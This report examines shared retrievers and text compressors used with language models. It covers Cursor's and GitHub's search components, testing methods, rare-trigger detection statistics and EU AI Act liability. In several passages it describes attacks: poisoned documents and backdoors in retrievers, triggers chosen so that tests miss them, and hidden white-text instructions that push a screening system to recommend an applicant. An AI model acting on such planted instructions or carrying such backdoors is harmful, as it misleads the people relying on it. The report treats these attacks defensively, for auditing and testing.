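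By July 2026, Cursor was retiring the component. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, records that semantic search was removed from the agent's capabilities on 8 July. In a Cursor forum thread started by Alphayellowcat, *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Cursor's staff said that models had become so good at exact-text search that semantic search was "no longer helping in a meaningful way".

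One user objected that grep needs a word to start from, whereas semantic search could find the code for shipping updates even if nobody remembered its name. Staff replied that current agents try several likely words at once, then read files to narrow the search. In another thread, *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, staff said that Composer 2.5 and other newer models "are tuned for that kind of search". The original Composer apparently gained the most from the embedding model, and less than a year later Cursor had tuned its successor to work without it.

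Cursor's switch is the clearest commercial example of a component losing its value because the models using its output changed. The evidence is limited, since the staff gave no accuracy figures and Cursor had other reasons to switch, such as no longer having to compute embeddings of customers' code or store them on its servers. An index can also save work even if it doesn't improve accuracy. In a hypothetical comparison by Rogut, which was not a test of two products, an agent using grep used 6,314 tokens to find code that an index could supply in 424.

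### GitHub Copilot's embedding model

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, instead added semantic search to its Copilot coding agent in March 2026. The agent then finished tasks in 2% less time with no change in quality, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026).

For code search in the VS Code editor, GitHub had trained its own embedding model on correct code samples and "hard negatives", samples that look right but do not answer the query. The training loss for a query with a correct sample *d*⁺ is

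$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s(d^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{d} e^{s(d)/\tau}}$$

Here *s* is a sample's similarity to the query, the sum runs over the correct sample and the wrong ones, and τ is a temperature. If τ is 0.1 and the correct sample has a similarity of 0.8, a single wrong sample with a similarity of 0.2 produces a loss of only 0.002, so the model learns almost nothing from it. If the wrong sample's similarity is 0.75 instead, the loss is 0.47. The model therefore learns mostly from near misses, which are wrong samples almost as similar to the query as the correct one. Language models helped to find these near misses, but GitHub does not name those language models, whose choices could have shaped what the component treats as almost right.

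The new model raised the average score on GitHub's retrieval tests from 0.362 to 0.498. In VS Code, the rate at which developers accepted suggested code rose by 110.7% for C# and 113.1% for Java. GitHub gives no such figures for other languages and does not compare results across main models. It does publish the mix of programming languages in the model's training data, including 36.7% Python, 19.0% Java and 4.6% C#. C# gained about as much as Java with about a quarter as much training data, so a language's share of the data does not reliably predict how much its users benefit.

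### What the published tests leave out

These evaluations measure whether a component finds the right material, saves time or tokens, or leads to better code. The accounts from Chroma, Cognition and GitHub report no tests for biased rankings, planted documents or backdoors, and neither does the main text of *FastContext*. A supplier may have run such tests without publishing them, but customers have no results to check.

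Suppliers publish some security information, mostly about keeping customers' data private. Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search*, written before the change, explains that Cursor encrypted file paths and discarded the code after indexing it. These measures protect the code from outsiders but would not stop a misleading comment in a repository from raising the wrong file in the rankings.

Customers may not know which component they are using. In *Delete index button disappeared*, a Cursor user reported the missing button as a bug and learned from the reply that the index it controlled no longer existed. The user had been checking the retired system's list of indexed files to see whether some large files were still using up tokens. Cursor's tutorial *Understanding your codebase* describes an agent that can search "by meaning" but does not specify whether the search uses an embedding model.

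### When many systems share a part

Open components can spread much further than one company's product. Researchers have used the retriever Contriever as the starting point for AAR and REPLUG, tested it for bias, and attacked it with poisoned documents and backdoors. Download counts for open components such as BGE-M3 and LLMLingua-2 are a rough guide to popularity, but they don't measure how many systems run a component or identify which models read its output. One company may download the same file every time it starts a server, while another downloads it once and copies it internally.

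Components with different names may also come from the same base model. Context-1 started from gpt-oss-20b and the FastContext explorers from Qwen3 models, so another search agent built from the same open model may have some of the same weaknesses.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, examined what such sharing could do to the people affected. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that organizations which share training data or models will produce more similar outcomes, so that the same people get bad results everywhere. They compared how often every system fails a person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently:

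$$H = \frac{P(\text{all systems fail})}{P(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \dots \times P(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}$$

If three employers' screening systems each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants and their errors are independent, all three reject the same good applicant 0.1% of the time. If a shared part causes every error, they all reject the same good applicant 10% of the time, and *H* is 100. Each system's error rate is the same in both cases, so an employer that tested only its own system would not notice the difference.

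In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, and the effect was larger for individuals than for social groups. The effects of sharing a base model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted it to each task. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) later studied commercial systems for text, images and speech. There were some inputs on which every available system failed, and improvements to one system rarely helped with them. The study did not establish that shared components caused these failures, since some inputs are harder than others. Neither study tested retrievers or compressors that serve several language models.

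Hu and colleagues compared six compressors, and all six separated linked facts on 5.4% of the questions. If their failures had been independent, they would have coincided on at most 2.5%. The compressors therefore shared some weaknesses, perhaps because questions with longer chains of facts are harder for all of them. Even so, if six products each used a different one of these compressors, all six would fail in this way on only 5.4% of the questions, compared with 32% to 60% if they all used the same compressor, depending on which one they chose.

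## How can a component be tested before it is paired with a new model?

Suppliers publish results for only a few reader models, so a developer who pairs a component with a new reader usually has to test the pair. Published studies already contain most parts of such a test.

### Every component with every reader

A cross-model matrix has a column for each source model's component and a row for each reader, and each cell holds the score for one pair. When the source model and the reader are the same, that score is the tailored score needed to calculate a tailoring gap.

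Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, built such a matrix from shortened prompts instead of trained components. Their prompt contained a worked example of turning programming requests into logical expressions. A search procedure cut the example into pieces and deleted any piece whose removal left the model's expressions unchanged. It then tried smaller pieces, and stopped when every remaining piece was necessary. They repeated this for six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, then ran each model's shortened prompt ten times on each of the other five, giving 30 cross-model pairs.

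At temperature 0, the least random setting, 22 of the 30 pairs produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. That average excludes the other eight pairs, which produced nothing in the required format. Counting them as zero would be fairer, because a user of those pairs would have received no valid answer.

| Temperature | Usable pairs | Average of usable pairs | Average of all 30 pairs |
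|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 78.1% | 57.3% |
| 0.5 | 28 | 75.1% | 70.1% |

Leaving out the failures adds about 21 points at temperature 0 and reverses the comparison between the two settings.

The full matrix also shows which prompts transfer poorly. Five of the eight failures came from one prompt, which Qwen-2.5-32B had shortened. That prompt gave perfect accuracy with Qwen-2.5-32B and no valid output with any other model, so testing it only with Qwen-2.5-32B would have missed all five failures. The prompt shortened by Gemma-2-9B averaged 96.7% with the other five models. Models did not always score highest with the prompt they had shortened themselves. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 90.8% with its own prompt and 100% with those from three other models.

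The matrix covers only two pairs of programming requests, and the same requests were used to guide the shortening. The ten runs per cell therefore measure random variation between runs but provide little evidence about other tasks.

A summary of every cell in a matrix can still hide failures. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) measures a compressor's stability as the standard deviation of its accuracy across three readers, divided by the mean. A compressor that scored 20% with all three readers would look perfectly stable. Some readers also make components look more alike than they are. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026) describes a reranker and a reader that were trained together and then swapped for off-the-shelf models. Joint training had made the reader less sensitive to the exact ranking, so a better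 reranker improved its answers less.

### Checking the output without a reader

A developer can test a component before pairing it with a new model by running it on texts with known properties and recording what it drops. The results apply to every reader model that sends the same queries, so the developer needs to test each component only once.

The simplest measurement is output length. Lukauskas recommends logging the requested and actual length for each language, because several failures produce no error message but cause the two to differ. When asked to keep 75% of Chinese passages, one version of LLMLingua-2 returned 20% more tokens than the original. Another version kept 25% when asked for 33%. The same log would have revealed the empty Chinese outputs from the second version of XProvence.

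For a retriever, the breakdown should include document source. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found no significant difference in average difficulty between document sources, but different retrievers did well on different ones. An overall score can therefore hide a retriever's poor performance on a particular collection. Pairs of human-written and machine-written passages, like those Huang and colleagues used, can test whether the retriever favors one kind.

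A developer can test a compressor by marking important items in advance and counting how many survive. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) lists content whose loss could make a system unsafe, including negations, refusals, privacy conditions and limits on scope. If a compressor shortens "do not share records unless a court orders it" to "share records court orders", the nouns and main verbs survive but the rule is reversed.

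The developer also has to test the reader models' answers, because compression can do damage that a check for missing numbers and names would not catch. When passages were cut to about a third of their length, LLMLingua-2 kept 70% of the tokens containing numbers in Lithuanian and 61% in English, yet reader models lost much more accuracy in Lithuanian. Lukauskas suspects that the compressor removed word endings that show who did what to whom.

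### Checking the answers

Each reader model should answer the same questions with the full input, with the component's output, and with the output of a plain method set to the same length, such as truncation or keyword search. Comparing the component's output with the full input measures how much accuracy is lost to compression, and comparing it with the plain method's output measures how much the trained component improves accuracy. A run with only the questions shows how many the model can answer without the input. A whole collection won't fit in a prompt, so a retriever should be compared with an untuned retriever instead of the full input.

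A simple method can be a hard baseline to beat. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) compared the text that compressors keep with the passages that people pay attention to. LLMLingua-2 matched people's attention less well than truncation did, and about as well as random selection. The comparison did not directly test answer quality, but it is a reason not to assume that a trained compressor beats truncation at every task. The baseline may also need tuning for each reader model. On one set of HotpotQA questions, *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found that keyword search was best for Gemma3-12B, embedding search for Qwen3-14B, and a mixture of the two for Qwen2.5-14B.

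All readers must receive identical text, because a compressor that writes summaries may produce a different one on each run, and that change could look like a difference between readers. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, stored one compressed version of each question's passages and confirmed with digital fingerprints that every reader received it. None of the eight earlier compression papers they examined documented that the texts were identical, and the main comparisons in those papers covered only two to four readers.

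In one test, 20 readers answered 500 HotpotQA questions both with the full passages and with sentences selected by a version of RECOMP trained on HotpotQA. Compression raised average accuracy from 33.0% to 40.4%. It changed 19.1% of all answers from wrong to right, but it changed about 12% from right to wrong, which was 35.7% of the answers that had been right with the full passages. A developer should count both kinds of change, since the change in average accuracy shows only the difference between them.

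With the compressor, the weakest reader gained 23.8 points and the strongest lost 0.2. A developer who tested it on a cheap, weak reader would have wrongly expected a large improvement on the strongest one. The size of this effect depends on the compressor. The gap between the weakest and strongest readers shrank by 75% with RECOMP but by only 16% with EXIT.

Panthi and Abdelfattah also tried testing only the weakest, middle and strongest readers as a shortcut. This found only 1.9% to 8.5% of the cases in which compression reversed the ranking of two readers. Much of the shortfall arises because three readers form only 3 pairs, while twenty form 190. Testing three readers may be enough to detect a general loss, but it can't show how an untested reader will respond.

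### A worked example

Suppose a company uses reader A to answer customers' questions from its policy documents and is considering switching to reader B. Compressor 1 was trained with A and compressor 2 with B. The test has 1,000 questions, and 100 of them depend on an exception, such as "no refunds on sale items". The table shows the percentage of correct answers, using invented numbers.

| Input | A: all | A: ordinary | A: exceptions | B: all | B: ordinary | B: exceptions |
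|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 71 | 71 | 71 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Keyword selection, same length | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Compressor 1 (trained with A) | 70 | 72 | 52 | 77 | 80 | 50 |
| Compressor 2 (trained with B) | 69 | 70 | 60 | 78 | 79 | 69 |

With keyword selection as the baseline, compressor 1 adds 10 points for A and 7 for B:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{77 - 70}{70 - 60} = 70\% \qquad \text{tailoring gap} = 78 - 77 = 1 \text{ point}$$

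The worst subgroup loss is the largest drop in score, compared with using the full text, in any group of questions. For compressor 1 with B, it is 78 − 50 = 28 points, on the exceptions.

Before the test, the company decided to accept a loss of up to 2 points on average and up to 10 in any subgroup. With reader B, compressor 1 meets the first condition, since it loses only 1 point on average, but it clearly fails the second because of its results on exceptions. There it scores 20 points lower than keyword selection. The average loss is still small because exceptions make up only a tenth of the questions. They lower the overall score by 2.8 points, and a 2-point gain on the ordinary questions adds back 1.8.

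Compressor 1 also loses 19 points on exceptions with reader A, so it had this weakness before it was moved to reader B. Compressor 2 meets both conditions with reader B. A company that looked only at retained gain and the tailoring gap might reasonably have kept compressor 1 and saved the cost of training another.

The test can reveal this weakness only because somebody labelled the exceptions. If the company had grouped its questions by product, the same failures might have been spread across all the groups and been harder to notice.

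### How many questions are enough?

The number depends on the size of the loss and on how many answers change. Let *δ* be the difference in accuracy between two inputs, and let *d* be the share of questions that the reader answers correctly with one input but not the other. The number of questions needed is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{7.85\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The formula rearranges a standard one that *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies to language models. In that paper's example, distinguishing 65% accuracy from 60% takes 1,028 questions, which corresponds to about a third of the answers changing.

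In the worked example, suppose that 36% of B's answers to the exception questions change with compressor 1. By the formula, detecting the 28-point loss then takes about 30 questions, so 100 are plenty. Detecting a 10-point loss with 20% of answers changing would take about 150. Detecting the 1-point tailoring gap with 15% changing would take almost 12,000, so the company can't distinguish that gap from zero. The same problem affects published results, such as the small tailoring gaps that Li and colleagues measured.

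A company that checks twenty subgroups should expect one false alarm even if none has a real loss, and a standard correction nearly doubles the number of questions needed per subgroup. Questions about the same document also tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than unrelated questions and a test needs more of them. Users can also underestimate the number needed. Kotawala found that three of five common formulas and calculators give 515 instead of 1,028 if the user makes a natural but mistaken adjustment for paired data.

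### Predicting the loss instead of measuring it

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PoC*, trained a small model to predict how much performance a text would lose at each level of compression. The user sets a minimum, and the system chooses the shortest version expected to meet it. If *M_r* is the reader's score when a share *r* of the text remains, and *M₁* its score with the full text, the predicted quantity is

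$$p(r) = \min\!\left(\frac{M_r}{M_1},\, 1\right)$$

Suppose the user wants to keep at least 90% of the full-text score. If the predicted score is 97% of the full-text score with half the text, 92% with 30% of the text and 70% with 20%, the system keeps 30% of the text.

The predictor consists of the first two layers of a small Llama model and takes 1.5 milliseconds per 512 tokens. To make its training data, Zhao and colleagues compressed texts to various lengths with LLMLingua-2, had Llama-3.1-8B answer from each version, and scored the answers.

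The predictions are too imprecise to guarantee a result for any single question. On five question-answering sets, the mean squared error was 0.113 to 0.159, or a typical error of 34 to 40 percentage points. A predictor that used the same average curve for every text had errors only 2% to 15% larger. The errors are large partly because performance on a question often stays perfect until the compressor removes a crucial fact, then falls to zero. The predictor also processes the text without the question, so it cannot identify which fact is crucial. Summaries get worse more gradually, and the typical error in predicting their quality was 13 to 20 points.

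The predictor probably needs at least some adjustment for each reader. Its training data depend on what Llama can answer unaided, because both *M_r* and *M₁* come from Llama's answers. If Llama can answer a question without the text, the text looks easy to compress, even though another reader may not be able to. Zhao and colleagues did not test the predictor with a second reader. It may still rank texts correctly from easy to hard for a new reader, and then rescaling its predictions would be enough. A developer could check this by running the new reader on 500 questions at five lengths (2,500 answers) and comparing the results with the predictions.

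Prediction may not be able to replace testing. Panthi and Abdelfattah tried to predict how much of the difference between readers would remain after compression, using the readers' full-text scores and the type of compressor. Their predictor did worse than one that used only the full-text scores.

### Rare triggers, changing readers and growing costs

A test on ordinary questions will usually miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. If a share *r* of questions contains the trigger, the chance that none of *N* random questions contains it is (1 − *r*)^*N*. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) uses this formula for rare rules in games. If one question in a thousand contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of missing it, and a test of 3,000 has a 5% chance. A system that handles a million questions would receive the trigger about a thousand times.

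Testers can find failures more efficiently by choosing inputs that are more likely to cause them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) evaluates methods for sampling a rare behaviour more often than it would normally occur. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using first-round results to decide which prompts to run more times, since a prompt that has never failed may still fail later. Both approaches need some idea of what a failure looks like or where it tends to occur, and an attacker can choose a trigger that reveals neither.

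Results can also go out of date when a provider changes a hosted reader but keeps its name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 observations of the configuration identifier that OpenAI returns with its models' answers. Over two months, none of the six model names they tracked, including those containing a date, reliably identified a fixed system. A new identifier may reflect only a change in hardware or software, so the answers may not have changed.

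In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 hosted models for changes in output. They sent each model the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities returned for the first token of the reply. They found 37 likely changes in 29 of the models. Of these changes, 34 affected models with openly available weights, so developers can be sure that an open reader model stays the same only if they run their own copy. At GPT-4.1's prices, this monitoring costs about $0.14 a year per model.

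Many services do not return token probabilities. For those, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies and costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives. A developer can use an alarm from either method to decide when to repeat the test, but the alarm doesn't show whether the component still works with the changed reader.

The full test requires many more answers as components and readers are added. Testing ten components with twenty readers on 1,000 questions takes 240,000 answers, including those for the full text and a plain baseline. Each new reader adds 12,000, and measuring its tailoring gap also means training a component for it. The check of the component's output does not have to be repeated for each reader, so developers can run it on every component first and run the reader tests only on those that pass.

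## Who is responsible for auditing a shared component?

Auditing a shared component means testing what it drops or favours and how that changes the answers, and keeping a record that others can check. Few laws require anyone to test a retriever or compressor before connecting it to a new reader. The main exception will be the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk uses such as hiring begin to apply in December 2027. These rules put most of the duty on the company that supplies the complete system, and largely exempt people who publish open components for free.

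### What each party can see, test and change

Four parties could carry out an audit, and none of them can do all of it.

| Party | Can see | Can test | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component's developer | Training data, source model, weights | The component's output on any text | The component |
| The host that distributes it | Files, documentation, users' reports | Files, and behaviour on standard inputs | Whether people can download it, and with what warning |
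| The firm that combines it with a reader | Its own documents, the shortened text, the answers | The pair in actual use | The choice of parts and their settings |
| The reader's developer | The reader and the text sent to it | The reader with popular components | The reader |

The component's developer can find many faults most cheaply. One test of a text compressor's output serves every user, whichever model reads that output. If the test costs €5,000 and 1,000 firms use the compressor, the developer could replace €5 million of repeated work by running it once. The developer also knows what the training data left out. However, it can't foresee every reader model or use, and it may be a university group that earns nothing from the component and would rather withdraw it than accept a legal duty.

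A host, such as a public model repository, can reach everybody who downloads a component. If one user discovers a backdoor, the host can warn the others or remove the file. But a large repository holds far more models than its staff could examine closely, and the host doesn't know what people will use them for. A "tested" badge could do harm if users took it as approval for a use the host never considered.

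The firm that combines the parts is the only one that can observe the component, the reader and the real documents together. It also chose the parts and benefits from the savings. The objections to relying on it are mostly practical. A small firm may lack labelled test questions and specialist staff, and it cannot inspect training data that the developer has not published. It also sees only its own failures, so if the same compressor fails the same people at fifty firms, each firm may think the problem is local.

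The reader's developer often has the most money and expertise, and its updates can change how the reader and a shared component work together. But it receives only the text left after compression, so it usually can't tell what is missing. Making it responsible for every component that customers might attach would be hard to justify, although it could reasonably be required to announce changes to the reader.

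Given these limits, the developer should test the component's output and publish the results, and the firm that combines the component with a model should test the answers in its own use. The host should pass on warnings. This works only if each party knows what it is responsible for and gets the information it needs from the others.

### Why the work can go unclaimed

Software developers often build from modules so that each team can work on one part without understanding the rest. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about guidelines for responsible AI. The engineers often regarded the guidelines' questions as outside their power, ability or responsibility. Many thought addressing them was the job of somebody earlier or later in the supply chain.

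This could happen with a compressor. Its developer can say that accuracy depends on the reader, and the firm using it can point to the developer's published benchmark. Both statements are reasonable, but neither party has tested the compressor with the firm's reader. The study explains how such a gap can arise without anyone acting in bad faith, but its 27 interviews can't show how common the attitude is, and it did not concern retrievers or compressors in particular.

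Even a company with good intentions has an "accountability horizon", a point in the supply chain beyond which it can't see (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023, *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*). Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, applies the idea to AI systems that call outside services while running. The company responsible for the system may not know all its suppliers, and a supplier may not know that anybody is using its service to judge job applications.

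Widder and Nafus recommend starting from the relationships people actually have, instead of guidelines that assume one person can oversee everything. Contracts are one way to do this, and the one the AI Act uses.

### Written agreements under the AI Act

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that uses a system is a deployer, and one company can be both. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, govern their data, keep records and achieve suitable accuracy and security.

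Under Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must make a written agreement (European Commission, *Article 25*). The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The supplier does not have to audit the component, and the provider remains responsible for the whole system.

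The agreement could require a compressor's supplier to name the languages in the training data, report how much text the compressor keeps in each language, and announce updates. Schnurr's list of information that suppliers might share fits this case well, since it includes bias assessments, gaps in the data, and how performance varies between inputs and settings. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, and keep it confidential.

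The current wording comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026 that amended the Act. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July. The amendment added "AI model" to the list of parts in Article 25(4) and made breaches of that paragraph punishable by fines. It also postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

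The new fines may not cover a company that supplies only a compressor. They apply to "providers and operators", and the Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. The compressor supplier may be none of these, so an authority might be able to fine the provider for lacking an agreement but not the supplier that refused to sign one.

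It is also unclear how far up the chain the duty goes. Schnurr argues that it should arise only where a supplier has a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. If a software company sells a document-search product containing somebody else's retriever, and a provider builds that product into a hiring system, the provider would make an agreement only with the software company, which would then get the necessary information from the retriever's developer. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it.

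This is more practical than asking the provider to find and contract with every supplier. But the information can stop at the first party that has no duty to pass it on, and a free component may come from such a party. Schnurr's proposals are not law. They come from a research programme that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the paper states that its views are the author's alone. In May 2026, the Commission was preparing its own guidelines on Article 25.

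Under another part of the article, anyone who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a general document assistant to rank job applicants, becomes its provider. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one.

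### Which open components are exempt?

Article 25(4) does not apply to third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. The accompanying explanation, on the European Commission's *Recital 89* page, encourages these developers to publish model cards and data sheets. A model card describes a model's purpose, training and known limits. These documents are optional, so such a developer can publish a compressor with no information about languages without breaching Article 25(4).

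The argument for the exemption is that open developers often can't control or even learn of later uses, and that a duty to audit could stop them from publishing. Open weights also let others do the testing. But the exemption covers some of the most widely shared components, where one good test would help the most people. Requiring developers to state briefly what they have and haven't tested would take far less work than requiring a full audit.

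Developers lose the exemption if they charge for the component or otherwise make money from it (Osborne, 2025, *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*). Putting the component in an open repository does not by itself count as making money. A company might therefore be exempt for weights it gives away but not for a paid service that runs the same weights.

It also excludes general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A small classifier that only marks words as keep or drop clearly falls outside that definition, but it is less clear whether Chroma's open search agent, Context-1, does.

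The Commission's 2025 guidelines on these models use a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. They are not legally binding, as SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* notes, but they will guide enforcement. OpenAI's figures imply that training Context-1's base model, gpt-oss-20b, took a little over 210,000 hours on H100 processors. If these ran at 40% of their peak speed, the total was

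$$210{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 0.4 \times 10^{15} \text{ operations/s} \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$$

The base model therefore probably passes the threshold. But under the guidelines, a model can pass it and still do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech. Chroma trained Context-1 for a narrow job, though its weights come from a general model and may retain many of that model's abilities. Testing Context-1 on unrelated tasks, such as translation and arithmetic, would help show whether they do.

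If Context-1 counts as general-purpose, its open licence would not exempt Chroma from Article 25(4). On Schnurr's reading, though, Chroma would have a duty only if it had a direct contract with the provider. A provider that only downloaded the weights might therefore have nobody to ask for help, whether or not Context-1 counts as general-purpose.

### Cybersecurity and product liability

Two other European laws cover some of the same failures. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under Article 13, a manufacturer must take care that third-party components, including free open-source ones, do not compromise its product's security. The checks suggested in the Act include reviewing a component's record of security updates, searching databases of known vulnerabilities, and running further tests. A manufacturer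 that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maintainer and fix it in its own product. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027.

The Cyber Resilience Act makes the company that combines the parts responsible for checking them, even when a component's developer is exempt. This duty would be relevant to the retriever backdoors that Xu and colleagues describe, although a database of known vulnerabilities is unlikely to list a backdoor that nobody has found. It would not help with a compressor that works badly in Lithuanian, because that is a quality fault rather than a security fault. The Digital Omnibus keeps this distinction. A high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but its provider must still show that the system is accurate and that the data are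 suitable.

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective and the product's maker controlled how the component was integrated.

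Suppose a compressor in a hospital's commercial software deletes "not" from "do not give with warfarin", and a patient is injured as a result. The software's maker could be liable, and so could a company that sold it the compressor. A volunteer who published the compressor outside any commercial activity would not be liable, because the directive excludes such open-source software. The maker could still be liable for the defect, so it has a reason to test free components as carefully as paid ones.

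The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files. Discrimination or purely financial loss is not enough by itself, so someone who loses a job opportunity because a compressor deleted a qualification would usually have no claim under the directive.

### Voluntary guidance

The most relevant US federal guidance is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), known as NIST AI 600-1. One of its twelve risks is "value chain and component integration", which covers parts a company can't trace and suppliers it hasn't properly checked. It suggests contract terms that let a company evaluate its suppliers. It also suggests reassessing a model's risks after adding retrieval, which comes close to requiring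 a test of each new pair of retriever and model. Following the document is voluntary, so it is binding mainly when companies or public bodies write it into their contracts.

The supply chain entry in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, published by a software security non-profit, warns that a model card does not prove where a model came from. It recommends checking suppliers, keeping an inventory of components, and verifying files with signatures and digital fingerprints. Verification can show that a file is the one its developer published, but it can't reveal a fault or backdoor that the developer introduced.

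Another entry, on vectors and embeddings, includes the example of a job applicant who hides instructions in white text on a white background, so that a screening system retrieves them and recommends the applicant. OWASP advises extracting text in a way that exposes hidden content and checking documents before adding them to a collection. Following this advice would help protect an employer from dishonest applicants, but the employer could still reject honest ones whose evidence the compressor had dropped.

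### A certificate lost in compression

In an invented example, a research group trains a text compressor on English documents, using model A's answers as feedback, and publishes it under an open licence. A hiring firm in the EU downloads the compressor and connects it to model B, a commercial general-purpose model. The firm receives 1,000 applications in English and 200 in Lithuanian for welding jobs, and every applicant has the required certificate.

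The compressor keeps the certificate in 97% of the English applications and 70% of the Lithuanian ones. Model B recommends rejecting everyone whose shortened application lacks it, and the firm follows the recommendations.

| Applications | Number | Wrongly rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Lithuanian | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All | 1,200 | 90 | 7.5% |

The overall error rate conceals a tenfold difference between the groups. Model B may be working perfectly, since it never receives the missing certificates.

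Once the rules apply, this would almost certainly be a high-risk system. Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment, and under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), authorities would assess connected parts as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The firm could not exempt the compressor by calling it mere preparation, because its output shapes the recommendation. Having a manager make the final decision would not change the classification, as Angene (2026) emphasizes for employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

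The hiring firm built the system and put it into service under its own name, so it is both provider and deployer. It would have to evaluate the risks to applicants, document how accurate the system is for the groups it will be used to assess, and keep records. This would obviously include testing the compressor separately in English and Lithuanian. If a software company had sold the firm the finished system, that company would be the provider and would have to do most of this work.

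The research group would have no duty under Article 25(4), because its compressor is free, open and not general-purpose. The repository that hosts the file would probably have none either. If the firm instead paid a cloud company to run the compressor, the cloud company would be supplying a service, and it would need a written agreement with the firm.

Model B's developer would also need an agreement with the firm. The developer already has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, which have applied since 2 August 2025 according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. These include giving documentation to companies that build on model B, but that documentation would not show what the compressor deletes.

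Article 25(4) seems not to cover model A's developer, because model A helped to train the compressor but is not part of the hiring system. The firm might never learn that model A was involved unless the research group published this.

To find the fault, the firm could translate a few hundred applications, compress every version and count the certificates that remain in each. It could use invented applicants, so it would need no sensitive personal data. If it also wanted to compare ethnic groups, the Digital Omnibus allows providers and deployers to process data on ethnicity to detect bias, but only under strict safeguards and if other data would not be enough.

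Rejected applicants would probably get nothing under the Product Liability Directive, but they would have a better chance under equality law, which already applies. EU law prohibits hiring practices that put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage without good justification, even if nobody intended it. A compressor that fails in one language could have that effect, though an applicant who saw only a rejection letter would struggle to prove it. Under the amended AI Act, equality bodies can ask the authority that supervises AI systems for a provider's documentation, which would help if the firm had recorded its tests by language.

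A private firm that puts the system into service before 2 December 2027 has to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules only if it significantly changes the design afterwards. The Act does not specify whether replacing model B counts as such a change. If the firm kept the same compressor and reader, it could use them indefinitely without having to carry out the Act's tests.
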